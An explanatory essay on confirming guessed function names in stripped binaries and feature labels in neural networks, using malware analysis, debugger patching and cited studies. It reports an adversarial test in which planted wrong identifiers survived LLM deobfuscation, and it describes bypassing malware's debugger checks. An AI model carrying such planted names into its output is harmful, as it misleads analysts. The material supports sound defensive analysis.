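# Confirming function names in binaries and feature labels in neural networks

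## What a function name and a feature label claim

Reverse engineering means working out how a program operates from its compiled file, without the source code its programmers wrote. Security analysts do this with malware, products whose makers keep the source private, and old software whose source has been lost. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field that similarly tries to work out how a trained neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, arrives at its output.

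Binary analysts and interpretability researchers both spend much of their time naming unnamed parts. An analyst might take a function, a block of code that other code can call, and rename it `bmp_create`. An interpretability researcher might take a feature, a direction or unit in the network's internal activity that can be treated as one nameable variable, and label it "Golden Gate Bridge". Either name can be wrong. Checking a name is easier if you know exactly what it claims, which takes some background on both kinds of system.

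### Compiling, stripping and the name sub_401580

In source code, programmers name functions and variables for human readers. A compiler translates the source into a binary, a file of instructions that a processor can execute. *REFORGE* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026), a method for testing how well language models name functions, describes how each stage of compiling C discards something that people need and the processor does not. Comments disappear, as do most types, which declare what kind of data a variable holds. An optimising compiler also copies small functions into their callers, merges identical code and deletes code that can never run, so some of the programmer's functions no longer exist as separate parts. In Koller and Schmidt's fifteen small test programs, the number of functions they could evaluate fell from 220 at the lowest optimisation level to 132 at the highest.

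Function names can survive compilation in the symbol table, which lists functions with their addresses, and in the debugging information, which links machine code to lines of source. The processor needs neither, so a stripped binary, from which both have been deleted, behaves the same as the original. Companies strip binaries to make files smaller and, as *XFL* (Patrick-Evans, Dannehl and Kinder, 2021) points out, to discourage reverse engineering and protect their intellectual property.

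Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names*. The C function `bmp_create` takes an image record, a width and a height. It stores the absolute values of the width and height, calculates the number of bytes in a row of pixels (three per pixel, with the total rounded up to a multiple of four), reserves memory for the picture, and returns 0 for success or −1 for failure. In the stripped version, the function is named `sub_401580` and its inputs are named `a1`, `a2` and `a3`.

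IDA, a widely used disassembler, generated that name as a placeholder. *Igor's tip of the week #34*, from IDA's maker Hex-Rays, explains that assembly syntax requires a name even where the file has none, so IDA makes one from a prefix for the kind of item and, by default, the item's address. Here `sub_` stands for subroutine, another word for function, and `401580` is the hexadecimal address where the function starts in memory.

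IDA and its rivals combine a disassembler, a decompiler and a debugger. The disassembler turns machine instructions into assembly language, one readable line per instruction. It also records cross-references, which link each place in a program to the places that call it, read it or write it. The decompiler reconstructs something close to C. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) describes disassembly as the first stage of decompilation, followed by the recovery of branches, loops and types. Many different source programs could have produced the same binary, and *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a decompiler does not in general recover the original. The debugger runs the program and lets the analyst pause it at a chosen instruction and inspect or change the contents of memory.

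### Tokens, layers and features

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. No step in training gives any parameter a meaning, so there are no lost names to recover.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both parts read from a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, and add their results back into it. By the middle of the network, the residual stream carries what the earlier layers have computed about that token in its context.

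Single entries of these vectors rarely mean anything. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than its vectors have entries, so it stores them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to separate those directions. Its encoder takes the residual stream as input and computes one number, the activation, for each of a very large set of features. Its decoder then approximately rebuilds the original vector from those numbers. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and it penalises activation so that only a few features are active at any one token.

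The arithmetic for one feature is short. The encoder multiplies the residual stream by the feature's weights, adds a fixed number (the bias), and replaces a negative result with zero:

activation = max(0, weights · stream + bias)

Suppose a toy stream has three numbers, and a feature has weights (0.5, 0, 1) and bias −1.5. At one token the stream is (2, −1, 3). The weighted sum is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, and adding the bias gives 2.5, so the feature is on with an activation of 2.5. At another token the stream is (−1, 2, 1). The weighted sum is 0.5, and adding the bias gives −1, so the feature is off. If the decoder's direction for this feature is (0.6, 0, 0.8), then at the first token the feature contributes 2.5 times that direction, or (1.5, 0, 2), to the rebuilt vector. The rebuilt vector is the SAE's version of the stream, and it equals the sum of all the active features' contributions plus a fixed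 offset.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and together these explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. About 65 percent of the 34 million features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. The rest initially had only index numbers, such as 34M/31164353, which describe a feature about as little as `sub_401580` describes a function.

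Some researchers use a transcoder instead of an SAE, which reconstructs its own input vector. *CIRCUIT INSIGHTS* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a transcoder as a substitute for a whole MLP that uses sparse features to predict the MLP's output from its input. An SAE feature therefore describes the network's state at one point, while a transcoder feature describes part of a processing step.

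### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison between networks and compiled programs takes much of its present form from *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal June 2022 essay by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. Olah compared the network's parameters to the program binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, its activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

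Nobody can understand a large network by trying inputs one after another, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. Reverse engineers have the same problem with programs, but they can read the code, which is a finite description of what a program does on every input. To understand code, though, they need to know what its variables stand for. The line `y = x + 5` is meaningless to a reader who doesn't know what x and y represent, and that depends on how other operations use them. Olah concluded from this analogy that breaking a network's activity into pieces that people can understand separately is arguably the central task of the field.

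His essay was not about how to check a proposed label. It also compares features to variables, not functions, so comparing a feature label to a function name stretches the analogy a little. This seems defensible because a feature holds a value, as a variable does, but also has a rule for computing that value and a fixed direction that it writes, which makes it something like a very small function. Transcoder features fit this description best.

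### How the first name gets proposed

Analysts usually form an idea of an unknown function before reading it line by line, by looking for beacons, which are recognisable clues such as a string, a constant or a library call. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical case in which an analyst sees a request for a secure random number next to several bit-shift operations and may assume that the function does cryptography. Library calls make good beacons because stripping leaves the names of imported functions, such as `malloc`, in the file. The system needs those names to connect the program to its libraries. In `sub_401580`, the call to `malloc`, which reserves memory, is one beacon. The threes and fours in the row calculation are another for analysts who know that the BMP image format pads each row of pixels to a multiple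 of four bytes.

Language models now make such guesses too. Xu and colleagues built GenNm, a system that proposes variable names for decompiled code. For `sub_401580`, it suggested `img`, `w` and `h` in place of `a1`, `a2` and `a3`. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to summarise the function with and without the new names. Without them, ChatGPT described the arithmetic correctly but could only suggest that the function sets up some data structure in dynamically allocated memory. With them, it wrote that the function initialises an image structure.

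A feature "fires" when its activation is above zero. To label a feature, researchers usually start with the text on which it fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues displayed examples from the top 20 texts for each feature they discussed. For feature 34M/31164353, these were passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, so they named the feature after the bridge. Nobody can read such lists for millions of features, so researchers automate the step. They run a large collection of text through the model, keep the passages with the highest activations, mark how active the feature was at each token, and give the result to another language model, which writes a description. Golimblevskaia and colleagues observe that these descriptions are often vague, and quote "variety of words on variety of topics" as a typical example.

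A name proposed in either of these ways is tentative. It has not yet met any evidence other than the evidence that suggested it.

### Trigger, computation and use

A short label tends to run together three different claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

The trigger claim is about which code calls a function and under what conditions, or which inputs raise a feature's activation above zero. Votipka and colleagues observed one analyst who labelled a function from its trigger alone. The analyst called it "tear down" code, which cleans up before a program exits, because it ran after the main function had finished.

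The computation claim is about what the part computes and from what inputs. ChatGPT got this largely right for the unnamed function `sub_401580`, identifying absolute values, a row size and a block of memory. Features need this claim too, because two features could fire on the same newspaper article about the Golden Gate Bridge but compute different things. One might do little more than match the words "Golden Gate", while the other might combine scattered clues about San Francisco, a strait and a red suspension bridge.

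The use claim concerns what the rest of the system does with the result. ChatGPT's summary of the nameless function missed this, because the arithmetic doesn't show that other code will fill the reserved memory with pixels. The gap between description and use can be wider for features. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that reading from the residual stream through the encoder and writing into it through the decoder are separate operations, and that either may be interpretable without the other. A feature might activate on a recognisable kind of word and mainly steer the next layer's attention towards that position. They argue that a description drawn from top-activating text cannot specify how switching the feature on or off changes the model's computation.

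Templeton and colleagues made a similar division when they listed what they had to establish for each label. The concept should reliably be present when the feature is active, which is a trigger claim. Intervening on the feature should also produce relevant behaviour, which is evidence about how the model uses it. However, forcing a feature on shows what effects it can have, and these may differ from how the model ordinarily uses it.

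### Why the first evidence cannot also confirm the name

Another analyst in Votipka and colleagues' study examined a botnet script. Scanning one function, he saw the addresses of Microsoft, Google and Bing, then calls that open a web connection to each, then a check on a constant before the function returns a value. He had seen the pattern before and concluded that the malware was testing whether it had internet access. He may well have been right, but the code shown in the paper also extracts the date from the server's reply and returns it if it falls after the start of 2014. A function that gets the time from a source more trustworthy than the infected computer's clock would look the same. The web addresses and connection calls fit "fetch the date" as well as "connectivity check", so an analyst has to see what the calling code does with the returned number to choose between them.

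Evidence favours one label over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first than under the second. The twenty texts that suggested "Golden Gate Bridge" do not help to choose between that label, "the phrase Golden Gate" and "San Francisco landmarks, this one above all", because each label was chosen to fit those texts and they all do so equally well. Distinguishing the labels requires other inputs, such as a description of the bridge that never names it, or a page about Alcatraz. Templeton and colleagues found that the feature also fires on images of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE on text alone. This counts against the phrase-matching label, whereas a twenty-first article about the bridge would not.

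Beacons can also mislead. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, GenNm proposed the name `key` for a variable in a loop of bitwise operations. The correct name had nothing to do with keys, and the researchers suspect that the model associated bitwise operations with encryption. The clue is similar to the bit shifts that can rightly lead an analyst to cryptography. Examining the loop more carefully would only have produced the same association.

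One guess can also be mistaken for evidence for another. ChatGPT's summary of `sub_401580` as image code isn't independent support for the name `img`, because `img` was already in ChatGPT's input. If GenNm had proposed `matrix`, the summary might well have described a matrix.

An analyst therefore has to check the guess against evidence that was not used to make it and that could show it is wrong. A function name is confirmed when the function's callers, data references and tested behaviour all support it and no check has contradicted it.

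## Checking a function name against its callers and data references

An analyst can check a tentative name against a function's callers and data references without running the program. This is a form of static analysis, and it relies on the disassembler's cross-references. For example, the analyst can open the list of places that call `sub_401580` and jump to each one.

Most of the evidence has to come from outside the function, because stripping leaves few words inside it. Koller and Schmidt asked seven language models for three candidate names per function, then tried choosing the name most similar to the meaningful words left in the decompiled body. The median body had two such words. In 69 percent of cases the method couldn't distinguish between the candidates, and across all 4,837 predictions it did slightly worse than keeping the model's first choice.

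### What the body leaves open

The function `sub_401580`, originally `bmp_create`, makes a good worked example because its body is short and the source gives the right answer. In the decompiled version that Xu and colleagues print, `a1` is the address of a record. The function fills this record with the absolute values of `a2` and `a3`, the row size and the address of the memory it reserves. The row size comes from this formula, in which the width is the absolute value of `a2`:

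row size = 4 × (3 × (width + 1) / 4)

The division discards any remainder. For a width of 5, 3 × 6 is 18, 18 / 4 gives 4, and 4 × 4 gives 16. Five three-byte items take 15 bytes, so the row has one byte of padding. For a width of 4, the formula gives 12, which needs no padding. The function then calls `malloc` with the row size multiplied by `a3`.

The function's body rules out some names. `bmp_load` would be wrong because the function never opens a file, and so would `bmp_clear`, because it never writes to the new memory. But the body fits `bmp_create`, `screenshot_init` and `sensor_grid_init` equally well, because any table of three-byte items with padded rows needs the same arithmetic, whether the items are pixels or temperatures.

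### Following the references outwards

The analyst first works out, for each caller, where the arguments come from and what the caller does with the result. Xu and colleagues show `bmp_create` on its own, so the three callers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Fictional caller | Source of `a2` and `a3` | What it does with the memory | Name it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| File loader | Bytes 18 to 25 of a file that starts with the letters BM | Copies pixels from the file into it, row by row | `bmp_create` |
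| Screen grabber | Windows, which reports the width and height of the screen | Copies the screen into it | `screenshot_init` |
| Weather logger | The number of sensors and the number of hours | Writes a three-byte reading into each cell | `sensor_grid_init` |

BMP files start with the letters BM and hold the image's width and height in exactly those bytes. If the file loader were the only caller, `bmp_create` would have strong support. If the screen grabber called the function as well, `screenshot_init` would be too narrow, but `bmp_create` would still fit, because Windows pads the rows of bitmaps in memory in the same way. If the weather logger also called it, `bmp_create` would be too narrow, even if the programmer had chosen that name, because a function that also sets up tables of temperatures isn't specific to images. Something like `padded_table_create` would describe it better.

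The next things to check are the functions that this one calls. Here the only one is `malloc`. (The decompiled code also contains `abs32`, but this most likely stands for a few instructions the decompiler recognised, not a call.) In other cases, a callee shows what the function does. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a function that the programmer of the TrojanCockroach virus named `getRemovableDisk`. ChatGPT first suggested names for a function that looks for an unused drive letter. After the researchers led it to a function that `getRemovableDisk` calls, it correctly concluded nearly the opposite, that the return value is the letter of a newly added drive. The difference matters because the virus uses this letter to choose which disk to infect next.

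Then the analyst follows references to strings, constants and global data. The body of `bmp_create` contains no strings or global variables, so the analyst has to look for them in the callers. If the file loader printed "not enough memory for bitmap" whenever the function returned −1, that string would support an image-related name and confirm that −1 means failure.

The record is harder to follow because cross-references usually link fixed addresses, and the memory that `malloc` reserves has no address until the program runs. The analyst must trace the pointer by hand from the caller into every other function that receives it. One of those functions might write the letters BM to a new file, followed by the width and height from the record, which would be good evidence for the name `bmp_create`.

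Last, the analyst looks for a reference that doesn't fit the name. Ten callers that all load BMP files provide little more evidence than one, so it's better to check the caller that looks least like the others first. In this example, the analyst would open the weather logger before a second file loader.

A mismatch can occur even when the name is right. BMP files can have a negative height, meaning that the rows run from top to bottom, and this may be why the function takes absolute values. But the call to `malloc` uses the original `a3`, not its absolute value. With a height of −10, the function would therefore request an impossibly large amount of memory, because `malloc` treats a negative size as a huge positive one. If the file loader passed negative heights and relied on the call succeeding, then either the analyst would have misread the function or the programmer would have made a mistake.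 Running the function with a negative height would help show which.

### What analysts do in practice

Between October 2018 and January 2019, Votipka and colleagues interviewed 16 reverse engineers, each with at least three years of experience. Each participant chose a program they had recently reverse engineered and repeated the work on a shared screen while the interviewer asked why they made each decision. The sessions lasted 70 minutes on average. Two researchers then sorted what they had seen and heard into themes.

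Fifteen of the 16 participants began by listing the program's strings and library calls. One ran a program, saw a pop-up message that the free version had limited features, and searched for the message in the disassembler because he expected the licence check to be close to the code that uses it. Participants then scanned the parts that looked promising. Seven traced what happens to a function's input, and four traced what happens to its output. None of them read more than 50 lines of code line by line.

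One participant's work shows why it matters how a caller handles a function's result. He suspected that a program could read memory before anything had been written to it. The main function reserved the memory, called `id_alloc`, and then read the memory. He looked for a path through `id_alloc` that never wrote to the memory and found two. Both returned −1. He could rule out the bad read only by also looking at the main function, which exits when it receives −1.

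Other inferences were much quicker. The analyst who identified "tear down" code because it ran after the main function made a reasonable guess, but a function that sends a final report could run at the same point. Another said he avoids any function with 100 cross-references, since it's "probably something like an error check the compiler added in". This saves time and is probably right more often than not, but he is guessing from the number of callers without reading any of them.

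The study can't show how well these habits work, because the researchers didn't score the names participants chose, and their counts only record who did or mentioned something.

Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, in *RE-Mind*, took measurements instead. They built a website that looks like a disassembler and recorded 72 people, 33 experts and 39 novices, as they worked on two small stripped programs for a total of 272 hours. The task was to find the input that makes each program print a success message. The first program, for instance, is a server that prints it once three clients have connected. Participants could follow cross-references and rename functions, but they had no decompiler, no debugger and no searchable list of strings. The site also blurred all the code except the block under the mouse pointer, so that the researchers could tell which block a participant was reading. (A block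 is a run of instructions with no branches inside it.)

Most experts and most novices worked forwards, from the main function into the functions it calls. Some people worked backwards, starting at the success message and following cross-references to the callers. Six experts and two novices did this on the first program. Four novices on the first program and eight on the second, but no experts, opened one function after another regardless of how they were connected. None of these strategies had a statistically significant relationship with how long people took.

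Both groups spent more time on blocks that prepare the arguments for a call than on any other kind, 19 percent for experts and 18 percent for novices. Working out what a caller passes in therefore seems to be slow even for experts. Experts saved time elsewhere by dismissing about 22 percent of blocks after a single look of under two seconds, compared with 7 percent for novices.

Mantovani and colleagues used speed to separate experts from novices, counting anyone who took more than 172 minutes as a novice, so we should expect the experts to be faster. The task also rewarded people for ignoring irrelevant functions. Someone checking a name has to be more careful about skipping functions, because the one caller that contradicts the name may look irrelevant at first.

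### Missing and misleading references

The list of callers may be incomplete because it can miss indirect calls. An ordinary call instruction specifies which function to run, but an indirect call takes the address from a register or from memory, so the instruction alone doesn't show which function will run. Xu and colleagues print part of a malware sample that finds the record for a command it has received, then calls the address in the record's second slot. *Disa* (2025), a paper on disassembly with machine learning, describes indirect calls as the hardest part of recovering a program's control flow. The same instruction can call different functions at different times, and several existing methods leave indirect calls out.

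An empty list of callers is poor evidence that nothing uses a function. If a table in the program's data holds the function's address, `401580`, the disassembler may record a reference from the table. The analyst then knows that some code can probably reach the function through the table, but not what arguments that code passes. Some tools use neural networks to predict the missing callers, but these predictions also need checking.

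Some of the surrounding code may also be missing. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) studied Java programs whose names an obfuscation tool had replaced with meaningless ones in *More Context, Mixed Results*. They point out that reverse engineers rarely have a complete codebase, so they gave language models one method (the Java term for a function) at a time, with varying amounts of the code around it. One of the methods they tested calls a method of the same name in its parent class. The call shows that there is a parent class, but only code outside the method identifies it.

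Inlining, where the compiler copies a small function into its callers, causes a different problem. Suppose the compiler copies `bmp_create` into the file loader but not into the weather logger. The logger is then the only caller on the list, which strongly suggests the name `sensor_grid_init`. Abusabha and Hwang describe tools that find copies of known library functions inside larger functions and turn them back into calls, but these only work for code the tool can recognise, and a program's own functions usually aren't in any library.

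If the source contained a `bmp_create` and a `sensor_grid_init` with identical instructions, the compiler or linker might merge them into one function. The analyst would then see two groups of callers using that function for different purposes, and neither original name would fit both groups.

Strings can mislead too, because whoever wrote the program chose them. A malware author could make a function that steals passwords print "bitmap error" when it fails. Following the cross-reference would show that the function uses the string, but not that the string accurately describes what the function does.

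*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) describes a similar test of Claude Opus 4.6 on two JavaScript programs, one that draws graphs by simulating forces between points and one that finds paths. Guzmán Lorenzo gave variables wrong names, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes points apart, and then obfuscated the code so that the names were in an encoded string table. When asked to recover readable code, the model kept the wrong names in all eight ordinary runs on the graph program and all five on the path-finding program. It also kept them in all 12 runs of a separate test on the graph program, which used four prompts, including one with a warning that the names might be adversarial and an instruction to check them against the algorithm.

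In 15 of 17 runs that Guzmán Lorenzo scored by hand, the model kept a wrong name in the code but described the operation correctly in a comment. When he asked for a fresh implementation instead, the wrong names appeared in at most 20 percent of runs on the graph program and in none on the other program. This is a small study by one author on essentially one model, and it used obfuscated JavaScript rather than stripped binaries. Still, it suggests that a model may not correct wrong names even when told to verify them.

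### When one guess supports another

Analysts rename functions as they work, and each new name appears wherever the program calls that function. One participant in Votipka and colleagues' study explained that a call to `40F880` means nothing to him, so once he has worked out what the function does, he renames it to "read file" and can then see that its callers read a file. If he's wrong, all of those callers will look as though they read files when they don't. Analysts are most tempted to skip the function with 100 cross-references, but a wrong name for that function would also spread furthest.

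Automated renaming depends on this kind of reuse. Xuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical system in *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent*. A language model first writes a name and a short summary for each function that calls no others, using only that function's code. The system then moves up to their callers. It gives the model each caller's code and the new names and summaries of the functions it calls directly, but not the code of those functions.

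Suppose such a system renames `sub_401580` to `sensor_grid_init` and summarizes it as setting up a grid of sensor readings. When the system moves up to the file loader, the model's input describes a function that opens a file, sets up a sensor grid and fills it, so the model might well output `load_sensor_log`. An analyst who later checks `sensor_grid_init` against its callers will find `load_sensor_log` and take it as confirmation. But the second name came from the first, so it isn't independent evidence.

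An accurate name can still mislead if it is imprecise. Xuan and colleagues give the example of a function renamed `unhookModuleExports`, which removes the hooks that security software uses to watch a program. They showed its caller to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked which attack techniques the code used. The model correctly answered that it disables defences, then added four techniques that the code doesn't use. One was intercepting passwords, which also involves hooks.

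Their remedy lets the model fetch the code of callers and callees as needed. In this example, reading the code of `unhookModuleExports` showed that it restores the original instructions of system functions, which established what kind of unhooking it does. But the model chooses which functions to fetch partly by their recovered names. It skipped `MapFileToReadOnlyMemory` because the name suggested a routine utility. That was harmless here, but an incorrect name that sounds just as routine could keep anyone from reading the function's code and finding the mistake.

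Passing names between functions can help. Xu and colleagues' system, GenNm, couldn't determine from one function's body whether a variable was `ip_hdr`, `tcp_hdr` or `udp_hdr`, the headers of three different network protocols. It got the right answer because the function passed the variable to another function, where GenNm had already named the matching input `ip_hdr`. At the end, GenNm also compares the candidates for each variable with the names of other variables that share its data, and favors the candidate closest to them in meaning. This is a sensible way to choose a name, but the finished names will tend to agree whether or not they're right, so their agreement can't count as a check.

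Tests of naming systems can miss this problem. The basic version of the function-naming task in *REBENCH* (2026) hides one function's name and restores all the program's other names, so a system never has to cope with its own earlier mistakes, which it would have to do in a real stripped binary. The test can be made harder by hiding more names.

An analyst can avoid circular reasoning by recording which names are confirmed and giving no weight to the rest. To check `sensor_grid_init`, the analyst would ignore the unconfirmed name of its caller, `load_sensor_log`, and read the caller's code. That code compares the first two bytes of the file with the letters BM, which is evidence that doesn't depend on any guessed name.

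## Checking a function name by running and altering the program

Reading the code of `sub_401580` left open what happens when a caller passes a negative height. An analyst can find out by running the function with a width of 5 and a height of −10. If the analyst has read the code correctly, the function will try to allocate 16 × −10 = −160 bytes with `malloc`, fail and return −1. If it returns 0, the analyst has misread something.

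Dynamic analysis, which means observing a program while it runs, works best when the analyst already has a specific guess to test. Votipka and colleagues saw reverse engineers use it this way. Their 16 participants mostly read code while getting an overview and looking for promising functions, then ran the program once they had a question about one of those functions. Thirteen ran code under chosen conditions to test a hypothesis, and 12 used a debugger.

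### Watching an ordinary run

The simplest runtime check doesn't alter the program. The analyst sets a breakpoint in the debugger at the start of `sub_401580`, then opens a BMP file that is 5 pixels wide and 4 high. If `bmp_create` is the right name, the program should pause there with 5 in `a2` and 4 in `a3`. When the function finishes, the record should hold 5, 4, 16 and the address of a 64-byte block of memory.

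Pausing the program also gives the analyst some information that cross-references don't. The program stores the address it will return to, so the analyst can see which code made the call, even if the call was indirect. The memory from `malloc` now has an address, so the analyst can find the code that fills in the pixels by setting a watchpoint, which pauses the program whenever an instruction writes there. But the breakpoint won't trigger when the program runs a copy of the function that the compiler inlined into a caller, because that copy is at a different address.

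One participant in Votipka and colleagues' study believed that a program would reach some possibly vulnerable code only if it had two input files, each with a particular string in its first line. She ran the program in a debugger with those files and followed its execution to see what was in memory at that point. Eight participants used other tools, such as file monitors and packet capturers, which record network traffic. These tools can also test a name. If a function named `send_report` runs and no traffic leaves the machine, the analyst should doubt the name.

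### Calling the function with chosen arguments

An ordinary run uses whatever arguments the program supplies, and these may not distinguish between two names. Suppose the analyst isn't sure whether `sub_401580` pads its rows. A width of 4 gives the same result either way, because those rows need no padding, but a width of 5 gives 16 bytes with padding and 15 without. The analyst can call the function directly from a debugger with a width of 5, instead of finding a file with that width.

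*Towards Automated Augmentation and Instrumentation of Legacy Cryptographic Executables* (Eldefrawy, Locasto and colleagues, 2020) automates this check for hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. The paper's tool, ALICE, looks for outdated hash functions in old programs by first searching the binary for known constants. MD5, for example, starts from four fixed numbers, one of which is 67452301 in hexadecimal. But an older hash function, MD4, starts from the same four, so ALICE can't distinguish the two by these constants.

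ALICE runs each candidate on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct MD5 digest. Because the order of the arguments is unknown, it tries every possible order. There are six if the function takes the data, its length and a place to put the digest, and two if it takes no length, for a total of eight attempts. An attempt that produces the right digest identifies both the algorithm and the order of the arguments.

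### Changing memory, branches and return values

Calling a function tests what it computes. An analyst can also change the result to see how the rest of the program uses it. *Altering Execution*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used debugger GDB, suggests such experiments to programmers who think they have found an error and want to know whether correcting it would fix the rest of the run.

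In the example, the analyst could let `sub_401580` finish and then change the row size in the record from 16 to 12. If the file loader and the drawing code both use that number as the distance between rows, each row will start 12 bytes after the start of the previous one. The fifth pixel of a row takes up bytes 12 to 14, counting from zero, so the first pixel of the next row will overwrite it. Every row but the last should therefore end in the wrong colour. Such a specific result is unlikely to happen by accident, so seeing it would be good evidence that the number is a row size and that the rows contain pixels.

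The analyst can also force a return value with a GDB command that abandons a function partway and leaves the program as if the function had just returned. Forcing −1 should make the file loader print its "not enough memory" message. Forcing 0 would be less informative, because the loader would use a record that the function had not filled in and would probably crash. The crash would show that the loader needs the record, but not why.

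Patching changes the program's instructions, so it affects every later call. In Votipka and colleagues' study, five participants patched the binary to send it down a particular path, and seven changed values in the Windows registry, where programs keep their settings. One participant was studying malware that checks whether it is running in a debugger, and he changed the check so that it always returned false. Such a change also tests the name given to the check. If the analyst has correctly named it `is_debugger_present`, the malware should now run as it would on a victim's computer, unless it has a second check.

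Altering a program can put it in a state that it would never reach unaltered. If an analyst patches a branch and a password prompt appears, the analyst learns that the code behind that branch can display the prompt, but not whether any ordinary input reaches that code.

### Comparing outputs with a known implementation

Sometimes the analyst already has code that does what the unknown function is supposed to do. Eight of the 16 participants rewrote part of a program in a high-level language, based on what they expected it to do. Five looked for a public implementation of an algorithm they thought the program used. They then compared this code's output with the original program's.

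One of them, an analyst with 15 years' experience, thought an encryption function in malware was probably Blowfish. *The Blowfish Encryption Algorithm* describes this cipher, which Schneier designed in 1993 and made free for anyone to use. It encrypts data in 8-byte blocks, with a key of 4 to 56 bytes. The analyst downloaded an open-source version and first compared its structure with the malware function's. Malware authors sometimes alter a standard cipher, and a small change is easy to miss when reading code, so he then ran both programs on a file of zeros to check "whether it's real Blowfish or if it's been modified".

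An unrelated cipher would have almost no chance of producing a matching output, because an 8-byte block has 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 18 billion billion. Calvet, Fernandez and Marion (2012), in *Aligot*, used this fact to build a tool that records a run, finds the loops in it, works out each loop's inputs and outputs, and tries those inputs on reference versions of known ciphers. They argue that a single matching pair of input and output is enough to identify most cryptographic functions.

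The argument is sound for unrelated ciphers, but the analyst was worried about a modified Blowfish, which could agree with the original on a great many inputs. A mistake in published Blowfish code shows how this can happen. In *Re*, a mailing list message, Williams (1996) passed on a warning about it from Mike Morgan, a hardware engineer. The faulty code packs the key into 32-bit numbers, four bytes at a time. It stores each byte as a signed number, so a byte of 128 or more counts as negative, and widening a negative byte to 32 bits fills the extra bits with ones. Those ones overwrite the key bytes already packed into that number, so if the fourth byte is 128 or more, the first three are lost.

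Ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation all have values below 128. If a key contains only these characters, the faulty code and correct Blowfish give identical outputs for every file. Morgan pointed out that most published test cases used such keys and so couldn't reveal the mistake.

The same kind of mistake went unnoticed for over a decade in `crypt_blowfish`, a widely used password-hashing library. Its author, Solar Designer, traced it to 1998 or possibly 1997 in *CVE request* (2011). The code had worked in his password-cracking program, so he had assumed that years of use had tested it. But few passwords contained the characters that triggered the mistake. When a password contained one such character, there was about a 3 in 16 chance that the library ignored one to three of the characters before it. He wrote that he should have tested those characters or compared his code with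 another implementation on many random inputs.

Testing with a file of zeros wouldn't show whether the malware reverses the order of the bytes in each block as it reads them, because zeros in reverse are still zeros. Random bytes would be a better test, with several keys, including some that contain bytes of 128 or more.

If the outputs differ, the analyst may have found a modified cipher, or may have given the reference version the wrong key or settings. *Cryptographic Function Identification in Obfuscated Binary Programs* (Calvet, 2012) describes a case where the cipher really was different. Several websites reported that the Storm Worm malware used a cipher called TEA. The code contained TEA's distinctive constant, its number of rounds and its usual operations, but its output didn't match TEA's. Calvet compared the code with the original source and found a misplaced parenthesis. The SilentBanker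 malware had the same mistake, and Calvet found a matching version of the code on a Russian website. The beacons had all supported the name `tea_decrypt`, but anyone who used standard TEA to decrypt the data would have got nonsense.

### Behaviour and purpose

A function can pass all of these tests and still have a name that misstates its purpose. A checksum, for example, is a short number calculated from a block of data and used to detect later changes to it. If an unknown function's outputs match those of a public implementation of CRC-32, a common checksum, on thousands of varied inputs, the name `crc32` is well supported. But the matching outputs don't show why the program calculates the checksum, so they can't confirm names such as `check_transmission` or `detect_tampering`.

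The callers can show what a checksum function is used for. One might run the function on each message from the network, compare the result with a number at the end of the message, and request the message again if they differ, which protects against accidental corruption. Another might run it on the program's own instructions and quit if the result isn't the expected one, which protects against people who patch the program. The analyst can test either interpretation by changing one byte of the data and seeing whether the program requests it again or quits, but this is still evidence about the caller rather than the function. If both callers exist, `crc32` is the best name for the function, and the analyst should record the two purposes in the callers' names.

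ALICE also replaces the outdated hash functions it finds, so Eldefrawy and colleagues had to consider what the program uses those functions for. An MD5 digest takes 16 bytes and a digest from its replacement, SHA-256, takes 32, so ALICE follows the digest through the program to find all the memory that has to grow. It can't fix a loop that prints exactly 16 bytes, because nothing in the binary identifies that 16 as the length of a digest. So ALICE can confirm that a function computes MD5 without finding every way that other code depends on the result. Researchers run similar substitution tests on neural networks.

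### Untested paths and programs that resist running

A run only tests the code it reaches. Calvet and colleagues therefore claim only that a match shows the program implemented the cipher during that execution. The analyst still has to find the executions that matter. If malware encrypts files normally until a certain date and then starts overwriting them, a test before that date would support the name `encrypt_file`. Analysts can reach more paths by fuzzing, or running the program on many varied inputs. In Votipka and colleagues' study, six participants chose the variations by hand, and one automated the process once he understood the program's inputs.

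Some programs behave differently under a debugger. One example is the caller that runs `crc32` on the program's own instructions. Debuggers usually create a breakpoint by overwriting an instruction, which changes the checksum and makes the program quit, so the analyst sees behaviour that the breakpoint caused. Hardware breakpoints avoid this by leaving the instructions alone, but processors support only a few at a time. Programs can also measure how long a piece of code takes and stop if a debugger has slowed it down.

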